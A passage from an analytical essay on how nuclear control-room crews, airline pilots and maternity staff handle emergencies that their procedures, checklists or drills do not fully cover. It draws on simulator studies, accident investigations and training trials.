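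Massaiu, drawing on an earlier analysis, describes the crew's entry into the functional recovery procedure as an innovative decision that went beyond the rules. The inspectors called it procedurally correct, since the crew was supposed to enter that procedure when diagnosis failed. Their account is better because they interviewed the operators and studied the procedures. The crew reached the right answer late, mostly by following its procedures.

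Before the shutdown, the assistant shift supervisor suspected a tube rupture and ordered steps to keep contaminated steam from reaching the outside air, though no procedure had yet identified the fault. The inspectors thought this prompt action may have prevented a release. But the operators would not go straight to the tube-rupture procedure, because that could make a different accident worse if they were wrong. Their fear was reasonable after Three Mile Island, where a confident crew had turned down the pumps that the core needed.

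The plant's training had the same flaw as its chart. In the simulator, radiation alarms sounded two or three minutes after a tube broke, so operators learned to expect a signal that the real event did not provide. No amount of practice on that simulator would have exposed the mistake. The review of the procedures also missed it. The industry group's general guidance referred to radioactivity in the steam plant, which Palo Verde changed to alarms in the steam plant. An independent reviewer from the reactor's manufacturer did not notice the difference.

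Palo Verde changed the question on the chart so that crews would also consider whether monitor readings were rising or a monitor had sounded recently. Wong (1993), an NRC official, recorded that by November the plant had a programme to rewrite its emergency procedures.

### What crews do when the procedure runs out

Simulators let researchers watch many crews handle the same event that their procedures do not fully cover. In Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, crews at two plants handled versions of two difficult emergencies during their regular training. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, for a total of 38 cases. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for anything they did that the current procedure step did not call for.

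The first emergency was a leak from the core loop into a low-pressure cooling system. At one plant, the crews reached a step that required them to find and stop the leak but gave no instructions for doing so. The other plant had a detailed procedure for this type of leak, but the crews could not get to it by following the steps. The early signs looked like those of a different leak, and by the time the right signs appeared, the crews had passed the point where they could switch to the detailed procedure.

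In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply and a relief valve on the pressuriser also leaked, much as at Three Mile Island. The procedures covered the water supply but did not help with the valve. Most crews still found the leak, because they worked out that the cooling they had started could not explain all of the pressure loss.

In one version of this emergency, the crews had to return to their earlier procedure after restoring the water supply, and some of its steps would have cut off the water again. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. The industry had warned in its own guidelines that operators would need "some judgment" at such points.

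Crews did worse in the version where they had to weigh one danger against another. They had switched off the automatic start of safety injection, and a caution warned that they might have to start it by hand if conditions got worse. Starting it would make up for the leaking valve but could delay the return of the water supply. Most crews did not realise that the decision was theirs, and waited until they reached a more explicit criterion.

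Roth and colleagues concluded that crews still need to form their own picture of an emergency. But in each scenario at least one crew, or roughly a tenth, failed to identify the source of the problem. The researchers also conceded that crews who followed the procedures by rote would eventually have reached instructions that prevented severe core damage, although only after conditions had become much worse. The study shows that crews use judgement and that it often helps, but it can't show how much, because it had no comparison group that followed every step literally.

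The 14 Swedish crews who handled the ordinary tube rupture at Halden also faced a harder version, inspired by Palo Verde. In this version the steam lines closed automatically, and there was no radiation for the crews to find at step 19. They took almost 21 minutes on average to get from E-0 to E-3, compared with seven in the ordinary case. Half missed the 25-minute limit for sealing off the steam generator, and the slowest crew took 45 minutes.

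Nine of the 14 crews transferred to E-3 without a written instruction to do so. Most of them had noticed the water level rising faster in one steam generator than in the others, and inferred that water was leaking into it. Massaiu writes that, in this and another difficult task, crews who made such decisions mostly succeeded and crews who followed the procedures to the letter mostly failed, typically by running out of time. The crew-by-crew records for the tube rupture are less clear. About five of the nine crews who transferred without an instruction met the time limit, compared with two of the other five. With so few crews, that difference could easily be chance.

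Part of the delay came from step 21, a seemingly mechanical step where the crews had to judge whether the pressure in the core loop was stable or increasing. The pressure was starting to fall, but one crew's operator called it stable, apparently going by the current reading instead of the trend. The crew moved to a procedure for stopping safety injection, held two meetings, restarted E-0 and missed the limit by more than five minutes. This is the same snapshot error as at Palo Verde, except that here a person made it while reading a correctly written step.

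The study was mainly meant to test methods for estimating how often operators fail. The crews' behaviour also surprised many of the analysts trying to predict it, who had assumed that crews would follow the procedures strictly. In its final report on the study in 2014, the NRC found that some estimates for the hardest tasks were too optimistic, partly because analysts tended to treat diagnosis as finished once the crew had picked a procedure. In practice, the crews kept making decisions throughout.

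### Strict crews and flexible crews

Some people in the industry attributed the Swedish result to a relaxed national attitude to procedures. The Halden researchers therefore invited five crews from three plants in the United States, where operators are known for strict adherence, and gave them three emergencies in which following the procedures literally would cause problems. The American crews also departed from the procedures, though to very different degrees. One crew was so reluctant to act without written authority that it searched back and forth through the procedures for a reason to turn off heaters that were counteracting its efforts. Crews from other plants turned them off without hesitation.

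The crews that followed procedures more strictly managed the emergencies worse. In a simulated loss of water to the steam generators, the two strict crews had to rely on emergency injection to cool the core for 137 and 118 minutes, while the other three needed it for 57, 96 and 73. Both strict crews also cooled the reactor vessel too fast, which can damage it, and none of the others did. Strictness did not consistently make the crews faster or slower at the main actions. In another scenario, a crew sent workers to take radiation readings but did not open the valves needed for the readings, because the written condition for opening them had not yet been met. The crew then forgot about the valves and lost a chance to correct its diagnosis.

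This evidence is too weak to conclude that strict rules made these crews worse. There were only five crews, and the researchers had designed the scenarios so that following procedures literally would fail. Strictness may also be partly a sign of a struggling crew, since Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. Two of the crews that differed most in one scenario came from the same plant and had the same rules.

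In a third Halden study, researchers counted every intentional action by six Swedish crews that the current procedure step did not call for. About 60% of these actions had good consequences for the plant. Crews who departed from the procedures more often did not perform better or worse overall, which suggests that departing is not a good policy in itself. Crews who performed better tended to make departures that worked. The researchers traced the bad decisions to a lack of engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

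Even the 60% is hard to interpret, because it counts trivial and critical departures equally and there is no record of what would have happened if the crew had stuck to the step. The kind of departure probably matters more than the rate, since a single bad one, like turning down the pumps at Three Mile Island, can outweigh many small good ones. Many of the extra things the American crews did, such as sending someone to look for a leak or studying plant diagrams, would do little harm if the crew's theory was wrong. Stopping a safety system is much riskier, though Massaiu's review does not compare the two.

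Operators seem to need to interpret steps whatever the format of the procedure. Massaiu cites a 1990s study at a French simulator with computerised procedures, where operators interpreted apparently simple steps in their own way. *Empirical Insights on Operators' Procedure Following Behavior in Nuclear Power Plants*, which uses a later American simulator study, also argues against treating the work as reading and carrying out one step at a time. A computer that read the instruments itself would prevent some misreadings by the crew. At Palo Verde, though, it would have given the same wrong answer, because the instruments were in fact silent and the chart's question covered only that moment.

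### Three views of adherence

Roth and colleagues set out three views of how closely operators should follow their procedures, and Massaiu developed them further. The views differ mainly on what to do after a crew has had to improvise.

On the first view, procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so engineers should respond to a gap by rewriting the procedure. Palo Verde did this, and its new question would probably have saved the 1993 crew a lot of time. But engineers have to discover a gap before they can fix it, and some gaps are hard to close. For example, crews could not reach the leak procedure because the signs appeared in the wrong order, and writers would have to anticipate every possible order to prevent this. Studies of significant events at nuclear plants found that most involved conditions the procedures did not cover, such as faulty instruments or more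 broken equipment than the safety analysis had assumed, though such events are also more likely to be counted as significant.

Others accept that the procedures have gaps but believe that crews who follow them will still avoid damaging the core. They would retrain a crew that improvises to follow the steps more closely, because a clever action might be wrong. This view has more support than its critics tend to admit. The Palo Verde crew followed its procedures and shut the plant down safely, and Roth and colleagues accept that following the procedures by rote would have protected the core in their scenarios. In the Halden study of lost water supply, some crews were late in starting the last-resort method of cooling, but all started it in time to prevent core damage.

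However, a crew that waits to reach the relevant step in the procedure uses up safety margin that it may need if something else breaks. At Palo Verde, the delay let more radioactive water into the steam side of the plant. Following a procedure literally is also sometimes harmful, as with the steps that would have cut off the restored water supply, or impossible, as when the crew had to decide what "stable" meant.

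In the third view, procedures support operators who understand what each step is for, and who may need to act ahead of the steps or choose a different path. Its supporters would respond to improvisation by training crews to do it well. This view gives the most accurate description of what crews do, including the American ones. But it relies on knowledge that not every crew seems to have, since a tenth of crews misread the fault in Roth's scenarios and 40% of departures from procedure did not help.

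The nuclear industry has not prepared control room crews very well for difficult decisions. Simulator training usually covers about the first hour after something breaks, when the guidance is most detailed, but difficult decisions become more common later. After Three Mile Island, American plants introduced the shift technical advisor partly to give the crew an independent view. According to Massaiu, early investigations and more recent studies both found that advisors often help the crew comply with the procedures instead. At Palo Verde, three advisors came to the control room, and the inspectors could not identify any key role they played.

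I would rely on following the procedures as a minimum and on judgement to do better, which is roughly what the Palo Verde crew did when it protected against a steam release before it had a diagnosis. This only works if the procedures protect the safety functions even when the diagnosis is wrong. The event-based procedures of 1979 did not, so a crew at Three Mile Island could not have relied on following them until it had recognised the leak.

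It may not hold in a severe accident either. Once the core has begun to melt, instruments may become unreliable or stop working and equipment may be missing, as operators found at Fukushima in 2011. Massaiu warns that the industry is writing its guidelines for such accidents in the same way as its emergency procedures, with detailed instructions that do not work without reliable plant readings.

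## Cockpit emergency checklists when the failure does not fit

An airline crew in an emergency has less time than a reactor crew and more to do. At Palo Verde, managers let the crews change shifts during the emergency. Two pilots at 30,000 feet have to keep control of the aircraft while they work out what has broken, and they have to land even if they can't identify the fault.

Pilots can consult the quick reference handbook, a manual of emergency and abnormal checklists that airlines keep in the cockpit. The NASA study *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) compared 11 sets of these checklists from seven North American airlines. Each set contained between 162 and 383 checklists.

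### From warning light to landing

The crew first has to notice that something is wrong. For most failures, sensors trigger a light, a chime or a text message, and the message usually matches the title of the right checklist. But between 13% and 36% of the checklists in the handbooks were for conditions with no alert of their own, such as a fuel leak or a blocked airspeed probe. A blocked probe sets off other alerts, which may warn that the aircraft is flying both too fast and too slowly. Pilots also learn to distrust some alarms. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, cite a count of 200 false cargo-smoke alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999.

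Usually one pilot flies while the other runs the checklist, but a confusing failure can take up both pilots' attention. In 1996 a blocked probe on a Boeing 757 sent a false airspeed to the captain's indicator and the autopilot. The autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle cut the power. The pilots agreed that the back-up indicator was right, but they never took over and flew by it, and the aircraft crashed.

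Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, which draws on interviews with more than 50 crew members and on simulator sessions, cites a study in which pilots made many errors recalling memory items even without stress. The number of memory items a pilot had to know ranged from one to 87 across the airlines' handbooks, and airlines flying the same type of aircraft disagreed about which emergencies needed them.

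The crew then has to find the right page, which depends on reading the signs correctly. In the simulator, crews often respond to a low-oil-pressure alert with the low-oil-pressure checklist when the engine has actually stopped. They also have to know where to look. In 1980 the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes searching for a cargo-fire checklist in the "abnormal" section of the handbook, but the airline had filed it under "emergency". All 301 people on board died. The search can't fully explain the deaths, because the crew landed the burning aircraft but nobody got out in time.

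Emergency checklists can be hard to work through. They branch, and in one of the handbooks, a crew that has lost both engines might have to jump six times within a single checklist. One manufacturer's checklist for an electrical failure ran to 12 pages. Some checklists also require arithmetic. Burian saw several crews in the simulator struggle to multiply a landing distance by a factor such as 1.725, and some instructors told them to double it instead.

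Finally, the crew has to decide where to land, and the instruction to divert may come late in the checklist. In three of the fuel-leak checklists in the 2014 study, it came in the middle or near the end. Few checklists explain what to do if the steps don't work. In 2000 the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 finished every relevant checklist for a fault in the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without fixing it. A dispatcher, who probably didn't grasp how serious the fault was, warned the captain that landing in Los Angeles would mean a delay of an hour or more. The crew kept troubleshooting, which seems to have made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed into the Pacific. Pilots have a fixed speed after which they no longer abandon a take-off, but this crew had no similar limit for when to stop trying to fix the fault.

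### What 107 incident reports show

To find out how often crews get through all this successfully, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of incidents. They sorted the events into "textbook" emergencies and others. A textbook emergency generally involves a single malfunction that has a good checklist and that crews practise often in the simulator.

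| | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergency | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Any other emergency | 6 | 79 | 85 |

86% of the textbook emergencies went well, compared with 7% of the others. One pilot wrote of their first engine shutdown in 20 years that "it felt like I had done it a thousand times before".

The gap is too large to be chance, but these percentages are not rates for aviation as a whole. Burian and colleagues say that pilots typically file a report when things have not gone well. Crews that dealt smoothly with a failure, whether odd or ordinary, had little reason to file one, so it's hard to tell which way this skews the comparison.

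A more serious problem is that the same researchers judged both whether an event was textbook and whether people handled it well, and the two judgements overlap. An event generally needed a good checklist to count as textbook. "Not handled well" covered mistakes by pilots and by people outside the cockpit, as well as faults in the checklists and other materials. An emergency with a bad checklist would therefore tend to fall into the bottom right-hand cell almost by definition, even if the pilots did everything they could. Flights in that cell did not necessarily end badly, since emergencies in the air rarely lead to accidents.

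The study is good evidence that preparation works when the event matches what the crew prepared for, but much weaker evidence of how badly pilots do when it doesn't, because the results don't show whether a crew coped poorly or had poor materials.

### Five flights that did not match the page

Accident investigations give a closer view of what goes wrong and how crews cope. The five flights below are famous, and people have studied them closely partly because four of the crews did remarkably well. They illustrate how a checklist can fail to fit, but not how often crews recover when it does.

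On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, flight 243, was levelling off at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore away. The crew landed 13 minutes later. They estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory because they had no time to read. One of the pilots recalled opening the handbook only twice, to look up the landing speed for a reduced flap setting and, after landing, to finish the evacuation. A flight attendant died when the fuselage opened, but everyone else survived. The written checklists were nearly useless during the descent, but having learned them seems to have helped the crew.

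On 2 September 1998, the pilots of Swissair flight 111 noticed an odd smell and a small cloud that soon disappeared. They had time to read a checklist at first, but they couldn't tell whether the signs came from normal air conditioning or from a fire, which was the actual cause. Canada's Transportation Safety Board estimated that the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete. The aircraft hit the sea about 20 minutes after the first smell, killing all 229 people on board.

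Canadian investigators calculated that even if the pilots of Swissair 111 had headed straight to Halifax after the first smell, the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before they arrived. Their findings therefore don't support the common claim that the flight proves the crew should have skipped the checklists and landed. The flight is still a strong argument against a 30-minute fire checklist, which could use up the time a slower fire would leave for landing.

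On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese at less than 3,000 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The crew had a checklist for double engine failure, but it assumed that the aircraft was at cruising altitude, with many minutes to glide. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, got through about a third of it before the aircraft came down on the Hudson River, roughly three and a half minutes after the bird strike. The steps he reached were for restarting the engines, which were too badly damaged to restart, though the pilots had no way of knowing that.

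Captain Chesley Sullenberger had meanwhile started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the checklist didn't call for it until much later. American investigators thought starting it early was critical because it kept the electrical supply and flight-control protections working. All 155 people survived. The crew had very few options, and Burian remarks that decisions may be most straightforward when time is short and options are limited.

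The crew of Qantas flight 32 faced too many checklists at once. On 4 November 2010, one of the engines on their Airbus A380 burst soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris cut through wiring and fuel and hydraulic lines. The cockpit display filled with fault messages, many with their own steps to follow. Even with three extra pilots who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the messages. Some called for moving fuel between tanks, which the crew declined to do because they no longer trusted the system that would move it. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he stopped going through what had failed and asked what still worked. All 469 people on board survived.

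Working patiently through every message was reasonable on Qantas 32 because the aircraft could stay in the air, but a crew with a spreading fire could not have spent 50 minutes doing so. Burian suggests that pilots need guidance on whether to complete as many checklists as possible when failures multiply, and the 2014 study does not settle the question.

On 19 July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces. The crew had no checklist for this failure. None of the 11 sets of checklists that Burian compared 25 years later covered it either, probably because engineers consider it extremely improbable. In American rules, that means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

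Such estimates usually come from multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, which assumes that nothing can break all the systems together. If each of three systems failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But on United 232 the three failures had a single cause, so multiplying the probabilities did not give the real risk.

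The pilots steered with the throttles, adding power on one wing engine and cutting it on the other. They radioed the airline's maintenance engineers, who had nothing to suggest. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles while the others flew, talked to the ground and prepared for a crash. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, about 44 minutes after the failure. The aircraft broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

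The captain, Alfred Haynes, gave much of the credit to training in how a crew shares out work and speaks up. This is only his account, but it is plausible because such training doesn't depend on which part of the aircraft has failed. Investigators later had pilots try the same landing in a simulator and concluded that airlines could not practically train crews to do it. A checklist written afterwards would therefore have been of limited use.

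### A warning that a crew did not act on

Sometimes the checklist fits and the crew never starts it. On 9 August 2024 Voepass flight 2283, an ATR 72 turboprop, stalled in icing conditions and crashed at Vinhedo, near São Paulo, killing all 62 people on board. Brazil's air-accident investigator, CENIPA, found that the airline had dispatched the aircraft with its airframe de-icing system out of order. According to Tim's (2026) summary of the final report of 23 July 2026, *Brazil's Final Report on the Voepass Crash*, the crew received eight low-speed warnings and did not carry out the required procedure. The investigators thought a heavy workload had probably narrowed the pilots' attention. When the aircraft stalled, the pilots pulled the nose up, the opposite of the recovery they learn in training.

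According to a timeline on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, the "degraded performance" alert sounded, with a single chime, during a radio exchange about when the aircraft could descend. The captain then went back to briefing the approach, according to Fear of Landing's *Icing, Systems, and Human Factors*, which draws on the preliminary findings. The alert meant that ice was already slowing the aircraft by 15 to 20 knots, but it was amber rather than red and came when the crew had other jobs that also seemed to need doing.

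An earlier crew had reacted to the same alert in much the same way. FlightGlobal reports that as an ATR climbed out of Guernsey, the captain mentioned the checklist for the alert but did not carry it out, and the crew did not run the severe-icing procedure either. The aircraft pitched and rolled violently before the pilots regained control. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but CENIPA was concerned enough about a possible design problem to recommend that Europe's aviation regulator review the alert's logic with the manufacturer.

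The Voepass crew's preparation had also failed before take-off. The same de-icing fault had appeared on three consecutive flights that day, but crews had told each other about it instead of writing it in the aircraft's technical log. An entry would have triggered maintenance and perhaps restrictions on where the aircraft could fly. Logging the fault would probably have protected the passengers more than a better emergency checklist.

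It is too early to draw any lesson about checklists from the Jeju Air crash of 29 December 2024, which killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The Boeing 737-800 hit birds, landed at Muan in South Korea without its wheels down and ran into an embankment. Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025) describes an unpublished update in which investigators found that the pilots had shut down the less damaged of the two engines. They did so 19 seconds after the bird strike, according to AAP's *Jeju Air jet still had working engine when it crashed*. That is very little time to find and read a checklist page, and in the update the investigators did not explain the shutdown or say whether the crew tried to consult one. The final report was expected in June 2026, according to Gulf News' *South Korea’s deadly Jeju Air crash*, but does not seem to have appeared.

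### Changing the checklists

The clearest change since Swissair 111 is in checklists for smoke and fire. An industry template that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2005 starts with general actions that make sense whatever the source of the smoke, and leaves source-specific steps until later. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants follow a similar logic. The template also includes instructions at several points to abandon the checklist and concentrate on landing if the fire is out of control or the runway is near. Burian (2006) argued in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* that fire checklists should mention an emergency landing early, so that the crew can start down before smoke overcomes them.

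A crew considers an early landing prompt when it reaches that line of the checklist, and may rightly decide to carry on. Ten minutes later the right decision may be different, but by then the pilots are well past the prompt and may be too busy to remember it. Repeating the prompt helps, but makes the checklist longer.

Other checklists have been slower to change. Five years after the Hudson landing, none of the 11 double-engine-failure checklists had an early exit for a crew already close to the ground. Four ended on the assumption that at least one engine had restarted. Only the Airbus A320 checklists mentioned a fuel leak as a possible cause.

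Checklist designers face a trade-off over length. A short checklist leaves the crew more attention for flying, but a longer one can remind a crew under stress that a hydraulic failure at cruising height will also affect the flaps, brakes and steering an hour later. Burian and colleagues knew of no standard for balancing the two. One approach is to put everything the crew will need through to landing in one place, which lengthens the checklist but saves the pilots from jumping between pages. Fewer than half of the double-engine-failure checklists did this to any degree.

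Many airlines have also moved urgent steps onto a card or the handbook's cover, and nine of the 11 handbooks had one or the other. On some aircraft, pilots can read the steps from the card instead of recalling them, which removes the risk of a memory error if the card is within reach. Burian couldn't establish how each airline meant its pilots to use the card, and some documents contradicted the airline's own experts.

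On aircraft with electronic checklists, such as the Boeing 777, sensors detect the failure and the system brings up the matching checklist, ticks off steps as the pilots complete them and skips branches that don't apply. This would have spared the Saudi crew their search, and it makes pilots less likely to lose their place. It helps much less with conditions that the sensors can't identify, such as many fuel leaks, because the pilots still have to work out that a checklist exists and find it. Some systems also need paper checklists. Two of the three A320 handbooks contained about ten that a crew must use in place of the ones on the screen, and only four were common to both. The flood of messages on Qantas 32 came from an electronic system.

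Evidence that any of these changes leads to safer landings is thin. Burian cites research showing that people under time pressure perform actions more consistently when they have a card, which supports the move away from memory items. The case for early landing prompts and single-page checklists rests mostly on accident reports and on what psychologists know about stress. Burian's 2014 comparison was a desk study, and Burian notes that only watching pilots use the checklists could show how well the designs work. Airlines could use their simulators to run the kind of comparison that Arriaga's team ran with surgical crises, but with both emergencies that match the checklist and ones that don't. A useful trial of a new engine-failure checklist would have to include failures at 3,000 feet as well as at 30,000, and some in which neither engine restarts.

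## What drills teach and how long it lasts

The pilots' incident reports suggest that drills help when the real failure resembles the practised one. They contain much less evidence about what a crew can apply from a drill in an emergency that looks different, or about how long the benefit lasts.

### What repetition does

The first time nurses connect a breathing mask in an emergency, the task takes all their attention. After enough repetitions they can do it almost automatically and focus on the patient. Drills also teach team members who does what, so the person responsible for chest compressions gets into position without being asked.

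Drills also make people quicker to recognise an emergency. Cranfield University's *How do pilots prepare for complex flight safety events?* observes that pilots find familiar events easier to verify and respond to. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said training helped them notice when they were disoriented in flight, though this is only their own impression.

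But people learn to recognise the drill, and a real emergency may look different. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes a model by Annemarie Landman and colleagues in which pilots understand events through a "frame", a mental picture of the kind of situation they are in. Pilots can act quickly while events fit the frame. When events stop fitting, they have to find another frame, which takes effort and is harder under stress. Stressed pilots may also settle on a frame that fits only partly because recent experience makes it easy to recall, and a recent drill could supply such a frame.

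School mathematics has a similar problem. A pupil working through a page of exercises on one method knows which method to use before reading each question, so the page gives no practice in choosing one. An exam that mixes topics also tests whether the pupil can choose the right method.

### When the event comes without warning

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, examined whether airline drills have this flaw. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on three events that airlines must rehearse regularly. Each pilot faced the events both as they were usually presented in training and without warning, as they might happen in flight.

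- **Stall.** The wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. In a typical drill the pilot slows the aircraft on purpose and waits for the warning. In flight, the pilot has to realise that the aircraft is stalling.
- **Low-level wind shear.** The wind changes suddenly near the ground. A pilot who knows that the exercise is about wind shear doesn't have to tell it apart from ordinary gusts.
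- **Engine failure on take-off.** The usual drill cuts the engine at about the speed beyond which the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway. The pilot knows in advance that the answer is to keep going.

The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar versions of the events. When an event came without warning, their responses were slower and less appropriate, and varied widely between pilots. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had practised the responses many times but had little practice in recognising the event and choosing a response.

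Landman's group noted that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 pilots a refresher on stall recovery, then put each through the same stall twice. One time the pilots knew it was coming. The other time they believed the stall exercises were over and a study of disorientation had begun, and the experimenter had them look down at a motion-sickness scale just as the stall started.

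The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure, such as pushing the nose down first. When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer of the four criteria, five of them three fewer, and none met more. All 20 still recovered without losing a dramatic amount of height. Looking away from the instruments may account for some of the difference, although pilots said the distraction was realistic. The pilots had also practised only briefly, and the researchers could not rule out that fully trained pilots would do better when surprised.

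An American study with more pilots found even weaker adherence. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, briefed 45 airline pilots on the recovery procedure. During what the pilots took to be a familiarisation flight into Washington, the simulator produced a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds. Ten pilots carried out the whole procedure correctly, and 19 managed the most important step, holding the nose down until the stall warning stops. All 45 recovered, but one lost nearly 1,700 feet after starting less than 2,000 feet above the ground.

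Some of these errors may have come from an older drill. Airlines used to teach pilots to add thrust and lose as little height as possible, while the new procedure has them lower the nose first. Eleven of the 45 pilots failed the thrust check, which the researchers designed to catch anyone trying to power out of the stall. A habit repeated for years may return under pressure, even after a briefing on the new procedure.

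Surprise is different from startle, the reflex that follows a bang or a violent lurch. A surprised pilot has to work out what is going on, whereas a startled one may understand the situation but be too shaken to think clearly. The narrative review reports that a startle can slow thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots sorted more slowly the more startled they said they were, but surprise was not linked to sorting speed. The sorting task measures spare attention, and a pilot with plenty of it can still pick the wrong procedure.

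### Varied practice

If predictable drills teach pilots to respond without recognising the problem, less predictable ones might work better. A Dutch experiment tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side, and at low speed the controls can't overcome the push. The pilot has to keep the speed up or reduce power on the good engine.

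Both groups of ten pilots practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs. One group knew which failure was coming and practised each type in a block. The other group practised the types in mixed order, with varied timing, side and wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and were told what it was after their first attempt.

The test that followed combined a failing engine, a weakened rudder and a crosswind at a different airport, and the pilots had to work out for themselves how to land. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. In the predictable group, four pilots lost control, and three added power when the controls stopped responding, which made things worse.

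The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that drifted steadily below the true speed. Varied practice made no clear difference here, and both groups took about two minutes on average to identify the fault. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots the principle of uneven thrust well enough to use it in a new situation, but did not make them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the study could have missed a modest general benefit.

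The varied group had less warning, more variety, and an explanation after trying instead of before, so it's hard to say which difference helped. The test came soon after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last through six months of ordinary flying.

Some instructors worry that unusual exercises could teach bad habits. To practise recovering from a full stall, for example, pilots have to fly past alarms that they should normally obey at once. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, compared two groups of 20 airline pilots. One group flew past the alarms into the stall themselves. The other took over a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it started.

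Both groups reacted to a later surprise stall in about two and a half seconds, so flying past the alarms did not seem to slow pilots' reactions to them. The group that had flown past the alarms and watched the stall develop was slightly better at telling real stalls from false ones, though this difference could be chance. Four pilots in the other group, but none in this one, mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall. However, the pilots who had flown past the alarms felt more time pressure in the surprise stall and lowered the nose less forcefully, possibly because they had never practised an immediate response. The researchers called the study exploratory because they had compared many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons. They recommended using both exercises.

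### Do drills change what happens to patients?

The simulator studies can't show whether drills prevent injuries. Childbirth offers better evidence because some of its emergencies are common enough to count. In shoulder dystocia, for example, the baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have a few minutes to free the baby, and pulling hard on the head can damage the nerves that control the arm. The usual first step is the McRoberts manoeuvre, in which helpers press the mother's thighs back towards her abdomen.

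Southmead Hospital in Bristol began yearly training for all its maternity staff in 2000, with practice on a mannequin. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared the four years before the training began with four years after. Use of the McRoberts manoeuvre rose from 29% to 87% of shoulder dystocias, and the share of these babies injured at birth fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Staff recorded shoulder dystocia in about 2% of births in both periods, so the injury rate is unlikely to have fallen only because they had started counting milder cases.

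A follow-up, *Prevention of Brachial Plexus Injury* (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2016), found that the rate of nerve injury had fallen further, to 1.3% of shoulder dystocias, and that none of the later injuries were permanent. The rate fell because the number of recorded dystocias more than doubled, from 262 to 562, while the number of injured babies stayed about the same, with six in the earlier four years and seven in the later four. The hospital probably kept its early gain for over a decade, which is still impressive given how many staff must have come and gone.

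Training did not have the same effect in Oxford. *Management of Shoulder Dystocia* (MacKenzie, Shah and colleagues, 2007) covers 15 years at a hospital there that had also introduced training. Staff used the McRoberts manoeuvre far more often than before, but nerve injuries did not fall. Staff can do the right manoeuvre and still injure a baby by pulling too hard, and records of the manoeuvre don't show how hard they pulled.

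*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test, THISTLE, a randomised stepped-wedge trial in 12 Scottish maternity units. A few staff from each unit took the Bristol team's PROMPT course, then ran the drills for their colleagues. The main outcome was the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10.

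THISTLE covered more than 87,000 births. When the researchers compared units by their scheduled start dates, the odds of a low score were 0.79 times what they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.01). But some units started early or late and two never started, and when the researchers used the actual dates, the ratio was 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22). A real effect should look stronger when the dates are accurate, and this one disappeared, so the trial is best read as finding no benefit. Members of the team that developed the course helped run the trial, which makes a disappointing result more believable.

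The figures don't support the explanation that Scottish babies were already doing too well for training to help. The Scottish units began with about 132 low Apgar scores per 10,000 births. In an earlier Bristol study, *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues, 2006), the rate fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000 after training, so the Scottish units had more room to improve than Bristol had.

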